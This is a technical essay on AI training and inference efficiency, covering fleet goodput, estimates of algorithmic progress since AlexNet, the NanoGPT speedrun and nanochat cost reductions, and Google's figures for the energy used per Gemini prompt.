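Scheduling goodput is the share of the fleet's total chip time in which jobs have all the chips they need. Runtime goodput is the share of that time in which a job makes progress that it later saves, so work lost in a crash doesn't count. Program goodput is the time the job's operations would take at peak speed divided by the time they actually take, so it is close to MFU. Overall goodput is the product of the three, so a fleet with values of 95%, 90% and 40% would have an overall goodput of 34%.

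Google's scheduling goodput was above 95% for jobs of every size, so better scheduling could add at most about 5%. The scheduler avoids interrupting the largest jobs, which take longest to restart, and usually interrupts medium-sized ones instead. Google doesn't publish the other two values for the whole fleet, so outsiders can't calculate the total.

It does report one large gain in program goodput. Many expensive jobs spent much of their time on communication, so engineers split transfers and calculations into smaller pieces that could overlap. This raised throughput to as much as 1.38 times its previous level. A language model with 500 billion parameters reached 72% utilisation on 1,024 TPUs, higher than any run in the table above, though on a much smaller cluster than most of those runs used.

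A gain in one fraction can be offset by a loss in another. If the chips already spend much of their time waiting for a slow data pipeline, a faster program makes them wait longer. Program goodput rises, but runtime goodput falls and the job finishes no sooner. Wongpanich and colleagues also saw runtime goodput fall for a time in large-scale offline inference, as models became too large for single chips and their weights had to be spread over several.

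They describe a life cycle for each type of chip. Program goodput starts low because the software doesn't yet suit the chip, rises as engineers adapt it, and falls again when the chip nears retirement and newer models no longer fit it well. Their graph is only illustrative, but the early part matches the InferenceX results. A fleet that keeps adding new chips will always have some at the low early stage, so its average utilisation can stay flat even while the software for every chip improves.

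## How algorithmic gains are measured, from AlexNet to language models

MFU and goodput describe utilisation (U), while an algorithmic gain lowers the number of operations required (F). Researchers measure an algorithmic gain by comparing how many operations older and newer methods need to reach the same level of performance.

### Retraining image classifiers to AlexNet's accuracy

Hernandez and Brown took their target from AlexNet's results on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. A model had to include the right label in its five best guesses for 79.1% of the pictures. The number of operations needed to train a model to this level fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, which means it halved about every 16 months, or fell by a factor of 1.7 per year.

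The table compares AlexNet with the models that later held the efficiency record. It shows how much of each saving came from fewer passes through the training images and how much from less computation per pass. A factor below 1 means the model needed more passes, or more computation per pass, than AlexNet.

| Model | Saving in passes | Saving in operations per pass | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|
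| GoogLeNet | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

The totals depend on how the comparison is set up. AlexNet came within 0.3 percentage points of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data. If its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been a factor of 30 instead of 44. Hernandez and Brown smoothed the schedule that controls how quickly the newer models learn, which often made those models look 2–4 times more efficient.

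"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" compares the factor of 44 with a factor of 11 from hardware. The 11 is calculated from the original Moore's law, a doubling every two years, over seven years, not measured on real chips. The operations needed for training (F) fall 44-fold while peak performance per chip (P) rises 11-fold, so training takes 484 times less time on the same number of chips. This holds only if utilisation (U) stays the same, because neither factor includes it. If utilisation fell from 40% to 20% on the newer chips, the speed-up would be 242.

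### A scaling law with time in it

Retraining a decade of language models would be expensive, so Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) mostly used other researchers' results in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected over 400 models and used the 231 for which they knew the date, size, amount of training text and score on one of a few standard collections of English text. The score is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token.

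They started from a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss from the size of the model and its training data:

**L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β**

In this formula, N is the number of parameters instead of the number of chips, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large both became, and the other letters are constants. To add algorithmic progress, Ho and colleagues replaced N and D with "effective" values that grow over time even when the real ones don't:

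**effective N = N × e^(g t), effective D = D × e^(h t)**

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and the rates g and h come from fitting the formula to the data. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so effective compute grows at the rate g + h. For example, if effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12 months, the operations needed for a given loss would halve every 8 months.

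The published result is also a halving about every 8 months, with a 90% interval of roughly 2 to 22 months. That is a factor of 2.8 per year, with an interval of 1.5 to 64. The first version of the paper gave a narrower 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. The estimate is uncertain partly because developers adopted better methods and larger budgets at the same time, which makes the two effects hard to separate statistically. Ho and colleagues also compared the compute of models that reached similar losses in different years. This more direct check gave halving times of 11.7 and 16.6 months for two targets, longer than the main estimate but within its interval.

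Extending the main trend from 2014 to 2023 gives an algorithmic gain of about 22,000 times. Later papers often give this figure for 2012–2023, the span of the whole dataset, but halving the compute needed every 8 months for eleven years would give a gain of over 90,000 times. Training compute grew about a million-fold from 2014 to 2023, so effective compute grew about 22 billion-fold.

Nobody has observed the factor of 22,000 directly. Ho and colleagues point out that no comparison in their data shows even a 10,000-fold gain, and that some innovations may help only large models. They don't claim that today's methods would let a tiny model match one trained with 22,000 times the compute.

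### A few changes whose benefit grows with scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran experiments to account for the 22,000-fold gain. In these experiments, called ablations, they undid one improvement at a time and measured how much more compute the model then needed. Their baseline was the LSTM, a network that reads text one token at a time and was widely used before the Transformer.

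At about 10¹⁵ FLOP of training compute, all the changes they tested, including the move to the Transformer, together reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 7.9. They added estimates from other papers for mixture-of-experts designs (2×), better datasets (3×) and better ways of splitting text into tokens (1.6×). Multiplied together, these factors give a gain of about 76×, which is 290 times smaller than the gain they were trying to explain.

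Most of the missing gain seems to come from the Transformer's advantage growing with the training budget. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of up to 29 million parameters and fitted a curve to each:

**L − E = A × C^(−a)**

C is the training compute in FLOP, and a larger exponent a means that the loss falls faster as compute grows. The exponent was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.089 for Transformers with early design choices. Setting the two losses equal shows how many times more compute an LSTM needs to match such a Transformer:

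**compute multiplier ∝ C^(0.089/0.067 − 1) ≈ C^0.33**

Each tenfold increase in compute therefore raises the multiplier about 2.1-fold. The fitted constants give a multiplier of about 14 at 10¹⁶ FLOP and about 1,400 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the budget that Gundlach and colleagues use for 2023. A developer who always trained at 10¹⁶ FLOP would have gained a factor of 14 once, while one whose budget grew every year would have seen the multiplier rise every year, even if nobody had invented anything after the Transformer.

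The other change that depends on scale is the division of compute between parameters and training text. An early recipe, named after its lead author, Kaplan, put most of any extra compute into parameters. The later Chinchilla recipe splits it more evenly, which reduces the compute needed by a factor of only about 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP but 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues calculated these factors from published formulas, assuming that developers had followed Kaplan's recipe, which is uncertain for many models.

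| Change | Compute multiplier at 2023 budgets | Share of the total, counted in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, with Kaplan's recipe | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's recipe to Chinchilla | 3.7 | 16% |
| Other changes, with no clear dependence on scale | 2.6 | 12% |
| All together | 3,360 | 100% |

The total of 3,360 comes from the latest version of the paper, while the abstract for ICML 2026 gives 6,930. In both versions, close to 90% of the gain, counted in doublings, comes from changes that depend on scale. Small models gained much less. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain could be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from ten years of Moore's law.

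The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. If developers train ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers without changing the design, the models' algorithmic efficiency rises by about 63% per year relative to LSTMs, but stays at a constant factor of 2 relative to ordinary Transformers, a rate of progress of zero.

### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The LSTM experiments stayed below about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the total for 2023 relies on extrapolating the curves by five orders of magnitude. *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), an essay in Epoch AI's newsletter by a co-author of the 2024 estimate, objects that the dependence on scale might change at larger scales. Extrapolating that far also magnifies the effect of small errors in the exponents.

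Gundlach and colleagues tested the effect of such errors by changing the gap between the exponents by 25% in either direction while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed. The total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The total of 22,000 lies within this range, so it is unclear whether anything remains to explain. The two changes that depend on scale accounted for most of the gain in every case.

The study describes its experiments as small and not exhaustive. It covers neither innovations after 2023 nor training after the main phase, and it includes no dataset tests of its own. It acknowledges that better-tuned LSTMs might close part of the gap, since few researchers have studied how to scale them. These limits make the exact total unreliable, but the experiments did measure the Transformer's advantage growing within the tested range.

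Scale might matter even more than Gundlach and colleagues estimate. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies in which the benefit of mixture-of-experts designs also grows with compute. It reaches a factor of 7 at 10²² FLOP in one study and 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other. Replacing the assumed factor of 2 with 7 would raise the total from 3,360 to about 11,800.

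Forethought also estimates how algorithmic efficiency would have changed without larger compute budgets, using figures from an earlier version of the paper. Efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 as training runs grew, but it would have risen only 155-fold if they had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. The halving time would have been about 13 months instead of 7, and nearly all of the remaining gain would still have come from the switch to the Transformer. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives a similar account, with a gain from the Transformer and perhaps another factor of 10 since 2018 from changes to the core learning algorithm, but it relies heavily on Gundlach and colleagues, so it isn't independent support.

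### Newer estimates use benchmarks instead of loss

Loss on old text collections is a narrow measure of what recent models can do, but individual benchmarks soon become too easy to show long trends. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They gave each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty on the same scale, so that a model scores 50% when the two are equal. They then related capability to training compute:

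**capability = k × ln(F) + b**

The slope k measures how much extra compute helps, and b reflects the quality of the methods and data. The estimate of k is 0.168, the average of the slopes within three generations of Meta's Llama models. Each slope comes from a single generation because those models share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 per year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

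This result depends heavily on k. The first two Llama generations give factors of 5 and 4 per year, while Llama 3.1 gives 20. If compute helps less, better methods must account for more of the observed progress. The calculation also assumes that gains are equal at every scale, which conflicts with the results on LSTMs and Transformers.

The best guess in Epoch AI's essay is a tenfold algorithmic gain per year, including gains from post-training. The table compares this with the other estimates, all of which are about training, not the price of running a model.

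| What researchers measured | Fewer operations per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers at AlexNet's accuracy, 2012–2019 | 1.7 times | – |
| Language-model loss, statistical fit, 2012–2023 | 2.8 times | 1.5–64 |
| Language-model loss, experiments extrapolated to 2023 | 2.1 times | 1.8–2.6 |
| Combined benchmarks, most capable models | 6 times | 1–50 |
| Combined benchmarks, models with the best methods (highest b) | 9 times | 3–40 |
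| Best guess, all training | 10 times | 2–50 |

The narrow range for the experiments covers only the 25% change in the exponent gap, so it understates the real uncertainty. The other ranges are wide partly because few developers publish their training compute. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used around a fifth as much training compute. Treating that difference as one month of algorithmic progress would imply a gain of 5¹², or over 200 million times, per year.

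Another weakness of the statistical fits is that they treat every developer as equally good at any given time. According to Epoch AI, Parker Whitfill has argued that this could bias the results in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower than the 2024 estimate. A simple comparison of two OpenAI models supports a moderate rate. gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, which implies algorithmic gains of a factor of 2–5 per year.

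### How much of the gain comes from better data

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold efficiency gain each year would make the newer model about a million times more efficient. The essay suggests that design changes are unlikely to explain that much and that better data accounts for most of the gain. It credits Beren Millidge with the best argument for this view. Developers used to train on largely unfiltered web text, but they now filter it carefully and add synthetic text, which other models generate to teach specific skills. They also spend heavily on data. Surge AI, a training data supplier, had over $1 billion in revenue.

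Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, can greatly reduce training compute. DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's performance with about 3% of the training compute, but the 3% leaves out the compute used to train BERT, the model it learned from. Distillation therefore saves compute only for a developer who already has the larger model. The same problem affects training on synthetic text generated by another model. Some studies try to exclude distilled models and still find fast progress, so distillation alone can't explain the high measured rates.

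The 2024 estimate can't separate gains in data from gains in algorithms, because a higher effective D could mean better text or a model that learns more from the same text. Direct comparisons of datasets show moderate gains. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study in which most older web datasets were within a factor of 3 of each other in efficiency, although its creators claimed a factor of 10 for their own new dataset. Newer datasets could matter more, and for this they cite a Dwarkesh Podcast piece from September 2026, *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. Forethought, however, cites work in which filtering helps less as compute grows, until using all the text is best.

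According to the essay, capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute. Data fits this observation better than scale does, because a multiplier that rises only with compute couldn't have contributed much. Better data still counts as an algorithmic gain if it reduces the operations needed for a given performance. But if developers choose data that resembles the benchmarks, scores can rise faster than usefulness, and the measured gain will be too large.

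### What an operation count leaves out

An operation count leaves out memory traffic and idle time, so it misses gains like FlashAttention's and can overstate or understate the time a new design saves.

For example, MobileNet, ShuffleNet and EfficientNet save operations with depthwise convolutions, which filter each channel separately. A 3 × 3 filter takes 18 operations per output. At two bytes per number, reading one input and writing one output moves at least 4 bytes, so the intensity is at most about 4.5 FLOP per byte. On a chip with a balance point of 330 FLOP per byte, such a layer can't exceed about 1.4% of peak. Suppose 5% of a network's operations are in these layers and run at 1% of peak, while the rest run at 50%. Overall utilisation is then about 14%. If AlexNet ran at 50% and this network needed 44 times fewer operations, it would train only about 13 times faster than AlexNet.

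Counting operations can also understate a gain. An LSTM has to finish one token before it starts the next, while a Transformer can process all the tokens of a training text at once, which makes it easier to keep a large chip busy. The factor of 352 compares only operations, so the Transformer probably reduced training time by an even larger factor.

Some utilisation gains appear in these studies as growth in compute. A developer who raises utilisation can use the extra operations for a larger model or more text, and the gain then appears in the scaling law as a larger N or D, not as better software.

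## What made GPT-2 cheaper to train

Developers have retrained GPT-2 many times since 2019, often publishing their code and timings. This makes it one of the few models for which researchers can compare the fall in the number of training operations with the fall in training time and cost.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight H100s. It starts from Andrej Karpathy's code, which trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 in 45 minutes. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) requires entries to match that run's loss of 3.28 on held-out web text, averaged over enough runs to rule out luck. Contestants may change the model, the training method and the code, but not the stream of training text. In January 2025, a 2.77-minute run would have set a record, but it broke this rule by using a better way of splitting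 text into tokens.

The clock also leaves out the time needed to compile the code. Jordan banned one compiler setting that saved about 3 seconds of training but added about 25 minutes of compilation.

According to METR (2026), a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, 36 contributors set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026. They cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes (about 86 seconds), a 31-fold speed-up. Four of the records are credited to an AI agent alongside a human. By April 2026, there were 82 records and the speed-up had reached 33-fold, which implies a time of about 82 seconds.

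Much of this progress came from updating an old training recipe. METR attributes a factor of 6.7 to techniques that contributors imported directly from papers or software libraries, 3.0 to ideas they adapted and 1.6 to ideas they invented. Most of the imports came in the first 20 records, which cut training time to 3 minutes by January 2025.

Later gains took more work. METR (2026) estimates that each 1% speed-up took about $200 of human labour before record 19 and about $2,500 after it. The $200 figure excludes the research behind the imported techniques. After record 19, no single record cut training time by more than 8%, but the cost of each 1% stayed roughly constant as the time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. These figures are rough because METR based them on interviews with two contributors and on an AI model's guesses at how long each change took.

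### Muon, FlexAttention and a fused kernel

Record 3 introduced Muon, a new optimiser. An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the parameters. The usual choice, Adam, scales the change to each parameter separately, while Muon treats a whole weight matrix at once. It starts from a running average of the gradients, which is a matrix G. Any matrix can be written as

**G = U S Vᵀ**

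where U and V describe a set of independent directions and S holds the strength of each. Muon replaces G with approximately UVᵀ, which keeps the directions but makes their strengths about equal.

Calculating U and V exactly would take too long, so Muon gets close with five rounds of matrix multiplication, which accelerators do quickly. It first scales G so that no strength exceeds 1. Each round then changes every strength s to

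**s′ = 3.4445 s − 4.7750 s³ + 2.0315 s⁵**

Suppose one direction starts with strength 0.5 and another with 0.1. After five rounds they are at about 0.77 and 0.71, so the fivefold difference has nearly disappeared. The strengths never settle at exactly 1, but Jordan found that this hardly affects training.

Jordan reports that Adam needs about 1.5 times as much text as Muon to reach the same loss in the speedrun, which makes Muon an algorithmic gain, and that Muon adds less than 2% to the running time. The record improved by only a factor of 1.26, from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. Overhead in the first version may explain part of the gap between 1.5 and 1.26, since record 6 later cut the time from 15.2 to 13.1 minutes by spreading Muon's extra work across the GPUs. Developers have since used Muon for much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

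Record 12 is harder to classify. It switched to FlexAttention, a tool in the PyTorch library that lets programmers specify which tokens may attend to which. FlexAttention compiles that pattern into a fused kernel that skips blocks of the score matrix where no attention is allowed. Training time fell from 7.2 to 5.03 minutes, a factor of 1.43.

The same record lengthened the model's context from 1,024 tokens to about 64,000. With ordinary attention, this would have required 64 times as many scores per token. The record therefore combines efficient software with a change to the model that lets it learn from longer stretches of text, and we can't tell from the training time alone how much each contributed. METR rates the contribution as relatively shallow because it mostly consisted of adopting an existing tool, but it was one of the largest single improvements.

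Record 60, one of the records that credit an AI agent, is a clear utilisation gain. At the end of each training step, the model gives every possible next token a score. The program squeezes these scores into a fixed range and calculates the loss. A new kernel fused these two operations to reduce traffic to main memory, as FlashAttention does for attention.

In mid-2025, each training step processed 262,144 tokens, or 32,768 per GPU. For each token, the model scores about 50,000 possible next tokens. At two bytes per score, this comes to 3.3 GB per GPU, which an H100 takes about a millisecond to read or write once. At record 78, a step took under 60 milliseconds on average, so avoiding just one read or write would save roughly 1–2% of that time if the batch was of similar size.

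### How much came from fewer operations

Hans Gundlach, who led the experiments on LSTMs and Transformers, analysed the speedrun in March 2026. He had AI models estimate how many training tokens and operations each record used. By his estimate, nearly all of the speed-up came from using fewer operations, and everything else contributed a factor of about 1.1. A 31-fold speed-up would then come from roughly 28 times fewer operations and 1.1 times more operations per second.

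AI models can misread code and logs, but Jordan's figures allow a rough check of Gundlach's result. Karpathy's run needed 10 billion tokens and 45 minutes, while the record in early 2025 needed 0.73 billion tokens and 3 minutes. Tokens fell 13.7-fold and time fell 15-fold, so tokens processed per second rose by a factor of 1.1. This agrees with Gundlach's result if the operations per token stayed about the same, but the check covers only the first 21 records. On a second track with a 350-million-parameter model, Gundlach found a larger gap between the reductions in operations and time, but fewer operations still explained most of the speed-up.

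Karpathy's code left little room to improve utilisation, because it already used FlashAttention, fused kernels and PyTorch's compiler. It processed about 3.7 million tokens per second. Schwartz, an engineer at the AI company Imbue, counts 854 million operations per token for this model, so the run reached about 40% of the eight chips' 16-bit peak.

The factor of 1.1 is also the net result of larger gains and losses. Record 6, which spread out Muon's extra work, made training 1.16 times faster. Record 7, which only upgraded PyTorch, made training another 1.09 times faster. Together they made it 1.27 times faster, which is more than the net gain over all the records. Other changes must therefore have lowered throughput, as Muon's overhead probably did at first. Some of the contributors' engineering effort seems to have gone into recovering speed lost to new methods.

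*How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* (2025), written by one of the contributors, sorts 16 changes from mid-2025 into machine learning and engineering. By its rough estimates, the changes saved 28 seconds in total, 9 of them through engineering. FlashAttention-3 saved 3 seconds. Changing the number of certain scaling parameters from 64 to 56 or 72 saved 1.5 seconds. The contributor wasn't sure why, but thought it might be because of how the GPUs read memory.

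The contributor's labels, "engineering" and "machine learning", don't quite match utilisation and algorithmic gains. One "engineering" change halves the operations in a step of Muon that multiplies a matrix by its own transpose. The result is symmetric, so the new kernel calculates half of it and copies the rest. The "machine learning" changes include wider use of 16-bit numbers, which is a change of precision.

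The speedrun's gains carry over at least partly to larger models. Jordan scaled up the October 2024 code to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short texts. This cost $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's code, a 2.5-fold improvement. On the small model, the same code was 3.4 to 3.8 times faster than the baseline. Jordan expects some of the tricks to fail at larger scales, especially those that impose extra structure on the model. None of the changes clearly becomes more beneficial with scale.

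### What remains of the cost since 2019

To estimate utilisation gains from before the speedrun, Gundlach compared the cost of training the largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, in 2019 and 2024. The original run cost roughly $43,000 to $50,000, and a replication by Karpathy cost $672. Gundlach estimates that the price of a given number of operations at peak speed had fallen about 10-fold and that Karpathy needed about 3 times fewer operations. That leaves

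**$50,000 ÷ 10 ÷ 3 ≈ $1,667, and $1,667 ÷ $672 ≈ 2.5**

The remaining factor covers better utilisation and anything else the other two factors don't include. Gundlach puts it at about 2.25, which would be consistent with an original training cost of about $45,000.

The remainder is very uncertain because it includes every error in the other numbers. Gundlach warns that the prices and the number of passes through the training text could easily be off by a factor of four. A remainder of 2.5 could then be anything from 0.6 to 10, and a value below 1 would mean that software had become less efficient.

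The hardware factor looks too high. Gundlach compares a TPU v3 device, with 420 TFLOP/s at $8 per hour, with an H100 at 1,979 TFLOP/s and $3.44 per hour. But 1,979 is twice the H100's ordinary 16-bit peak of 989. Nvidia gives the higher figure for 8-bit arithmetic, or for 16-bit matrices in which half the entries are zero. Using 989 lowers the hardware factor from 11 to 5.5 and raises the remainder from 2.5 to about 4.5.

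### nanochat and the 600-fold fall in cost

Karpathy's more recent training code, nanochat, allows a more direct calculation. nanochat's *Leaderboard* ranks versions by how long they take on eight H100s to beat the largest GPT-2 on CORE, a score that combines 22 tests of knowledge and reasoning. In January 2026, Karpathy reported in a post quoted by Willison (2026) that nanochat did this in 3.04 hours for about $73. OpenAI's original run took 168 hours on 32 TPU v3 devices and cost about $43,000. The cost had fallen about 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold per year.

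*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* roughly splits this fall in cost into a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from optimisations and 8 from better data, which multiply to 600. Byrnes presents the split as a plausibility check that he didn't examine in detail.

Operation counts can be used to test his split. A run log in the nanochat documentation on Mintlify shows 4.33 × 10¹⁹ operations in 10,949 seconds, a rate of 50% of the 16-bit peak of eight H100s. For the original GPT-2, Karpathy's figure of 100 billion training tokens, or about 10 passes through the dataset, implies 6 × 1.5 billion × 100 billion = 9 × 10²⁰ operations. At peak speed, the 32 devices could have done 8.1 × 10²¹ operations in 168 hours, so utilisation was about 11%.

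OpenAI never published the number of passes, though. Epoch AI considers 12 the most likely value, but its average estimate is closer to 20. Doubling the passes doubles both the operations and the implied utilisation in 2019.

| Source of the saving | Byrnes' split | Calculated with 10 passes | Calculated with 20 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Fewer operations (algorithms and data) | 5 × 8 = 40 | 21 | 42 |
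| More useful operations relative to peak | 2.5 | 4.5 | 2.3 |
| Total | 600 | 590 | 590 |

Byrnes' split fits well with 20 passes, but 10 passes would make the utilisation gain almost twice as large as he guessed. Either way, the fall in operations is the largest factor. If the logged run used nanochat's 8-bit training option, some of the gain in the third row would come from lower precision.

Operation counts can't separate the factor of 5 for learning algorithms from the factor of 8 for data. nanochat trains on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, while GPT-2 used pages linked from Reddit. Gundlach suspects that better text of the same quantity saved only a factor of 2 to 4. He thinks much of the rest came from using data better, because OpenAI trained on the same text many times and probably chose a poor balance between model size and amount of text. He also cautions that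 FineWeb-Edu may suit a test like HellaSwag unusually well. The same could be true of CORE, in which case a model trained on educational pages might match GPT-2's score more cheaply than one trained on ordinary text.

The cost has kept falling. Blockchain News (2026) relays a March 2026 post in which Karpathy says nanochat took 2 hours to train, using 8-bit numbers and a new dataset. At the January price per hour, that is about $48, or 1/900 of the 2019 cost.

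### Why estimates of the gain range from 75-fold to 707-fold

Parker Whitfill also compared training GPT-2 today with training it in 2019. METR reports that he found a 707-fold total speed-up on fixed hardware, while Gundlach found a roughly 75-fold cost reduction. But both estimate that the number of operations needed fell by a factor of about 1.6–1.7 per year.

It's unclear what the 75 covers. Dividing $50,000 by $672 gives 74, but that ratio includes cheaper hardware and leaves out the speedrun. Multiplying the roughly 30-fold fall in operations during the speedrun by the remaining factor of 2.5 also gives 75, and only this version would be comparable with Whitfill's figure.

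In that case, the two analyses differ almost entirely on throughput. A gain of 1.6–1.7 times per year compounds to between 27 and 41 times over seven years. To reach Whitfill's total of 707, throughput must have risen by a further factor of 17 to 26, compared with Gundlach's 2.5. METR says that Whitfill's total includes gains from 16-bit numbers and FlashAttention. The gap is probably because Whitfill measured how slowly 2019-style code would run on a modern chip, while Gundlach started from what OpenAI paid for a run on the chips of the time.

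Schwartz's experiments show how much this choice could matter. His plain implementation of GPT-2 small, with 32-bit numbers, standard attention and one text per batch, processed 27,026 tokens per second on an H100. Switching to 16-bit numbers made it 1.59 times faster. FlashAttention, PyTorch's compiler and a fused version of the optimiser brought the total speedup to 2.9 times. He reached about 3 million tokens per second on eight H100s after further changes, including larger batches, which is 14 times the original speed per chip.

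Karpathy's code for the 45-minute run was faster still, at 17 times the speed per chip of Schwartz's plain code. Most of that gain came from using 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers, which raises the H100's peak from 67 to 989 TFLOP/s, a factor of 14.8. Utilisation rose by a factor of only 1.16, from 34% of the 32-bit peak to 40% of the 16-bit peak.

This is close to the 17–26 that Whitfill's total implies, so the baseline could explain most of the gap, though Whitfill may have used different code. A batch of one text is also an unfairly slow baseline, since developers in 2019 used larger batches. At best, larger batches could have brought the plain code up to the 32-bit peak, which would reduce the factor from 17 to about 6.

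The gain in throughput therefore depends heavily on the starting point:

| Starting point | Compared with | Gain in throughput relative to peak |
|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM on one V100 in 2019, 30% of peak | Large training runs of 2022–2025, 38–55% | 1.3–1.8 |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 run in 2019, about 11–22% | nanochat in 2026, 50% | 2.3–4.5 |
| Plain 32-bit code on an H100, 2.3% of the 16-bit peak | Karpathy's code in 2024, 40% | 17 |
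| Karpathy's code in 2024, 40% | Speedrun records up to 2026 | about 1.1 |

This also explains why estimates of the gain from optimisations range from 2-fold to 20-fold. Byrnes' factor of 20 is relative to a "slapdash" early implementation, as in the third row, and he expects a factor of perhaps 3 once the easiest improvements have been made. A reply to his essay, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, estimates a factor of about 2 from actual large runs, as in the first row.

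The first two rows are the better guide to history. TPU v3 devices already multiplied 16-bit numbers by default, so OpenAI probably already had most of the gain from lower precision in 2019. Someone who still runs plain 32-bit code on an H100 could speed it up 17-fold without buying anything. But a developer starting from Karpathy's 2024 code could gain at most another factor of 2.5 from utilisation at 16-bit precision, and the speedrun's contributors have achieved a net factor of only about 1.1.

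## What cut the energy of a Gemini prompt 33-fold

Companies rarely publish efficiency figures for the large models they run for millions of users, but Google did so in August 2025. Between May 2024 and May 2025, the energy used by the median text prompt in Gemini Apps, its AI assistant, fell 33-fold to 0.24 watt-hours (Wh). Google attributes a factor of 23 to model improvements and 1.4 to better machine utilisation. These multiply to about 32, and the difference from 33 is probably due to rounding.

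### What the 0.24 Wh covers

Google measured the power drawn by the machines that serve Gemini's users, instead of running a benchmark. For each model, it added up the energy over at least a day and divided it by the number of prompts. In outline,

**energy per prompt = PUE × (energy of active machines + energy of idle machines) / number of prompts**

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity that reaches its computers. Google's average is 1.09, so cooling and other overheads add about 9% to the computers' electricity use.

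| Component | Energy per median prompt (Wh) |
|---|---|
| Active accelerators | 0.14 |
| Ordinary processors and memory in the same machines | 0.06 |
| Idle machines kept ready for use | 0.02 |
| Data-centre overhead | 0.02 |
| Total | 0.24 |

The estimate falls to 0.10 Wh per prompt when counting only the accelerators in the most efficient tenth of data centres. Many earlier estimates used a similar boundary, so a comparison between them and the wider figure of 0.24 Wh can be off by a factor of 2.4 even if the models use the same amount of energy. The wider figure still excludes the energy used to train the models.

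According to TechRadar's *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops*, no third party has verified Google's data. But an outside estimate makes the 0.24 Wh figure plausible. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, 2025) estimates a median of 0.31 Wh per query for models with over 200 billion parameters on H100 servers, with half of the estimates between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh.

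The starting point looks less typical. A 33-fold fall to 0.24 Wh implies that a prompt used about 7.9 Wh in May 2024, some 25 times what Oviedo and colleagues estimate for a well-run service. Google may have been using a much more compute-intensive model then, or running it inefficiently. Either way, part of the 33-fold fall probably comes from an unusually high baseline.

### How the median can jump

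Google calculates its median energy per prompt from each model's average, not from the energy of individual prompts. It ranks the models from lowest to highest average energy per prompt, counts prompts up this ranking until it reaches half of the total, and reports the average for the model it has reached.

Because the reported figure is a median, it depends on which model serves the middle prompt. Suppose a service has a small model that uses 0.25 Wh per prompt and a large one that uses 4 Wh. If the small model answers 45% of prompts, the median is 4 Wh. If the company raises that share to 55%, the median drops to 0.25 Wh, a 16-fold fall, although neither model has become more efficient. Mean energy per prompt falls only from 2.31 to 1.94 Wh, a factor of 1.2.

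Without knowing each model's share of prompts in 2024 and 2025, we can't tell whether something like this happened at Google. If it did, the switch would presumably count towards the factor of 23. It would be a real algorithmic gain if the smaller model answered as well as the larger one had. In Google's announcement of the study, *Our approach to energy innovation and AI’s environmental footprint*, Gomes (2025) says that responses improved over the year but gives no measurement of quality.

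Google chose the median because a few prompts with very long texts, or sent to models with few users, can distort an average. That is reasonable for describing a typical prompt, but total energy use depends on the average. TechRadar notes that Shaolei Ren and Alex de Vries-Gao, who study the footprint of computing, told reporters that Google should not have compared its median with their averages.

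The mean energy per query can be much higher than the median. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that a billion queries a day would use 0.7 GWh, or 0.7 Wh each on average, more than twice their median. If 10% of those queries were about 15 times as long, as when a model reasons at length, the daily total would rise to 1.7 GWh. The median would hardly change, because the other 90% would still be ordinary queries.

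### What the 23 and the 1.4 contain

In Google's breakdown, "machine utilisation" means how fully the company uses the machines it has set aside for Gemini. Unlike MFU, this measure counts a machine that is waiting for memory as active. Google says it reduces idle time by moving models between machines as demand changes.

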